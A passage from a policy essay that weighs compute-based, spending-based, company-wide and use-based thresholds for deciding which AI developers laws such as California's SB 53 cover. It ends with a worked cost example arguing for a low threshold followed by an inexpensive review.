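- If a training run fails and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, does the repeated work count twice?
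- If a model keeps learning while people use it, does all that use count as training?
- If a covered model designs a more efficient one, does the law cover the new model because of how it came about?

The European Commission has shown that a regulator can answer questions like these, but its guidelines also show how much detail the answers need.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some dangers don't come from any single model. A company might fail to protect a secret training method, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large one. They compare AI companies with banks, whose products can become risky overnight if the bank's procedures fail. American law regulates many financial firms by characteristics such as size, but approves medicines one at a time because a medicine changes little after it leaves the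 factory.

The proposal to use a spending threshold changes what the law measures but keeps a numeric line. Its proponents accept that laws often need proxies but consider compute a poor one. A spending threshold also serves most of the purposes drafters gave for using compute. A company can usually tell from its budget whether the law will apply, start-ups are exempt, and nobody has to test a model first. The case for a numeric threshold is therefore stronger than the case for basing it on compute.

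Spending is also hard to define. The sample law counts spending on research into models meant to perform "a wide range of intellectual tasks" with abilities comparable to human thought. Suppose a company spends $700 million on chatbots and $500 million on a model that lets household robots understand speech and plan chores. The law covers the company only if the robot model is general enough for the $500 million to count, and deciding that requires a standard. Such disputes would probably be rare if only five to ten companies spend close to $1 billion.

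A company could also divide its research among subsidiaries so that none reached the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply, fairly convincingly, that banking and employment law already treat closely connected companies as one, and that with so few companies at the frontier, an attempt to evade the rule would be obvious.

They have a weaker answer for dangerous models from companies that spend less. The California report cites the Chinese company DeepSeek to show that a small organisation can develop an influential and potentially risky model. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread widely, and that they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. A compute threshold has the same weakness, but it can cover a small company that trains one very large model.

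Another proposal is a mixed approach in which training one model above a compute threshold brings the whole company under the law. The company might then have to report regularly on important new abilities in any of its systems, so nobody would need to decide whether an altered version counted as a new model. SB 53 partly follows this approach, but it still ties many duties to individual frontier models. A fully company-wide version would still rely on counting compute, with all its difficulties, but each developer would need to cross the threshold only once to be covered.

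### What a number leaves out

Whichever measure drafters choose, a threshold focuses attention on what people can measure, even when they cannot fully measure the risk, as the California report observes. Officials may look closely at large training runs because they can count the operations, and pay less attention to who uses a model or which tools it can control. *Beyond FLOPs* adds that compute thresholds may push developers towards designs that need less computation, whether or not these are safer. It still argues for clear lines, because a qualitative test with several parts would create too much uncertainty.

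In *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, Frazier and Reddie (2025) propose looking mainly at how people use a model and whether its training data suits that use. They compare a large pickup truck driven slowly by a careful adult with a small Fiat driven by a teenager at 90 miles per hour. The Fiat is more dangerous even though the truck is more powerful. They note that both drivers must obey the same speed limits and licensing rules.

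The comparison with traffic law supports rules about use, but it does not show that size is irrelevant. Traffic law uses numbers to regulate both vehicles and driving. American drivers, for example, generally need a commercial licence for a vehicle rated at 26,001 pounds or more, however carefully they drive.

Frazier and Reddie are mainly concerned with harms such as bias and false answers, which often come from small models in sensitive settings. A coverage test based on use suits these harms well. Colorado's 2024 AI law, for instance, applies to systems that play a substantial part in "consequential" decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. A use-based test is less suited to deliberate misuse, and Newsom's case against SB 1047 had the same weakness. Training data may be a more helpful test for misuse, and Biden's order combined it with compute in its lower threshold for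 biological models.

Many critics and supporters of compute thresholds, even Frazier and Reddie, accept that a threshold could trigger closer scrutiny of a model's data and intended uses. Heim describes thresholds as an initial filter, and the California report concludes that if lawmakers use them at all, they may work best as a cheap way to find developers that deserve a closer look.

A filter has two stages. A number selects a model, and then someone examines it to decide which duties should apply. SB 53 omits the second stage, so a developer that passes the compute and revenue thresholds has the full set of duties without any official considering whether its model is dangerous. The EU's presumption is closer to a filter because a provider can argue for an exemption. Supporters of SB 53 could reply that its duties consist largely of disclosure, which is a form of scrutiny. That reply would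 be weaker if California added baseline safety requirements and emergency shutdowns.

If legislators use the number as a first filter, they should set it to select too many models rather than too few, because the second stage can only remove models, not add them.

Suppose developers release 100 large models in a year and ten are dangerous. A threshold of 10^26 selects 15 models, including five of the dangerous ones, and a threshold of 10^25 selects 50, including nine. If each selected model is examined at a cost of $200,000, the lower threshold costs an extra $7 million and finds four more dangerous models. If each selected model must instead meet permanent duties costing $5 million, the lower threshold costs an extra $175 million, most of it spent on harmless models. The argument for using a threshold as a filter therefore supports a low threshold followed by an inexpensive examination,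 whereas the American states have combined a high threshold with no further examination of the models it selects.
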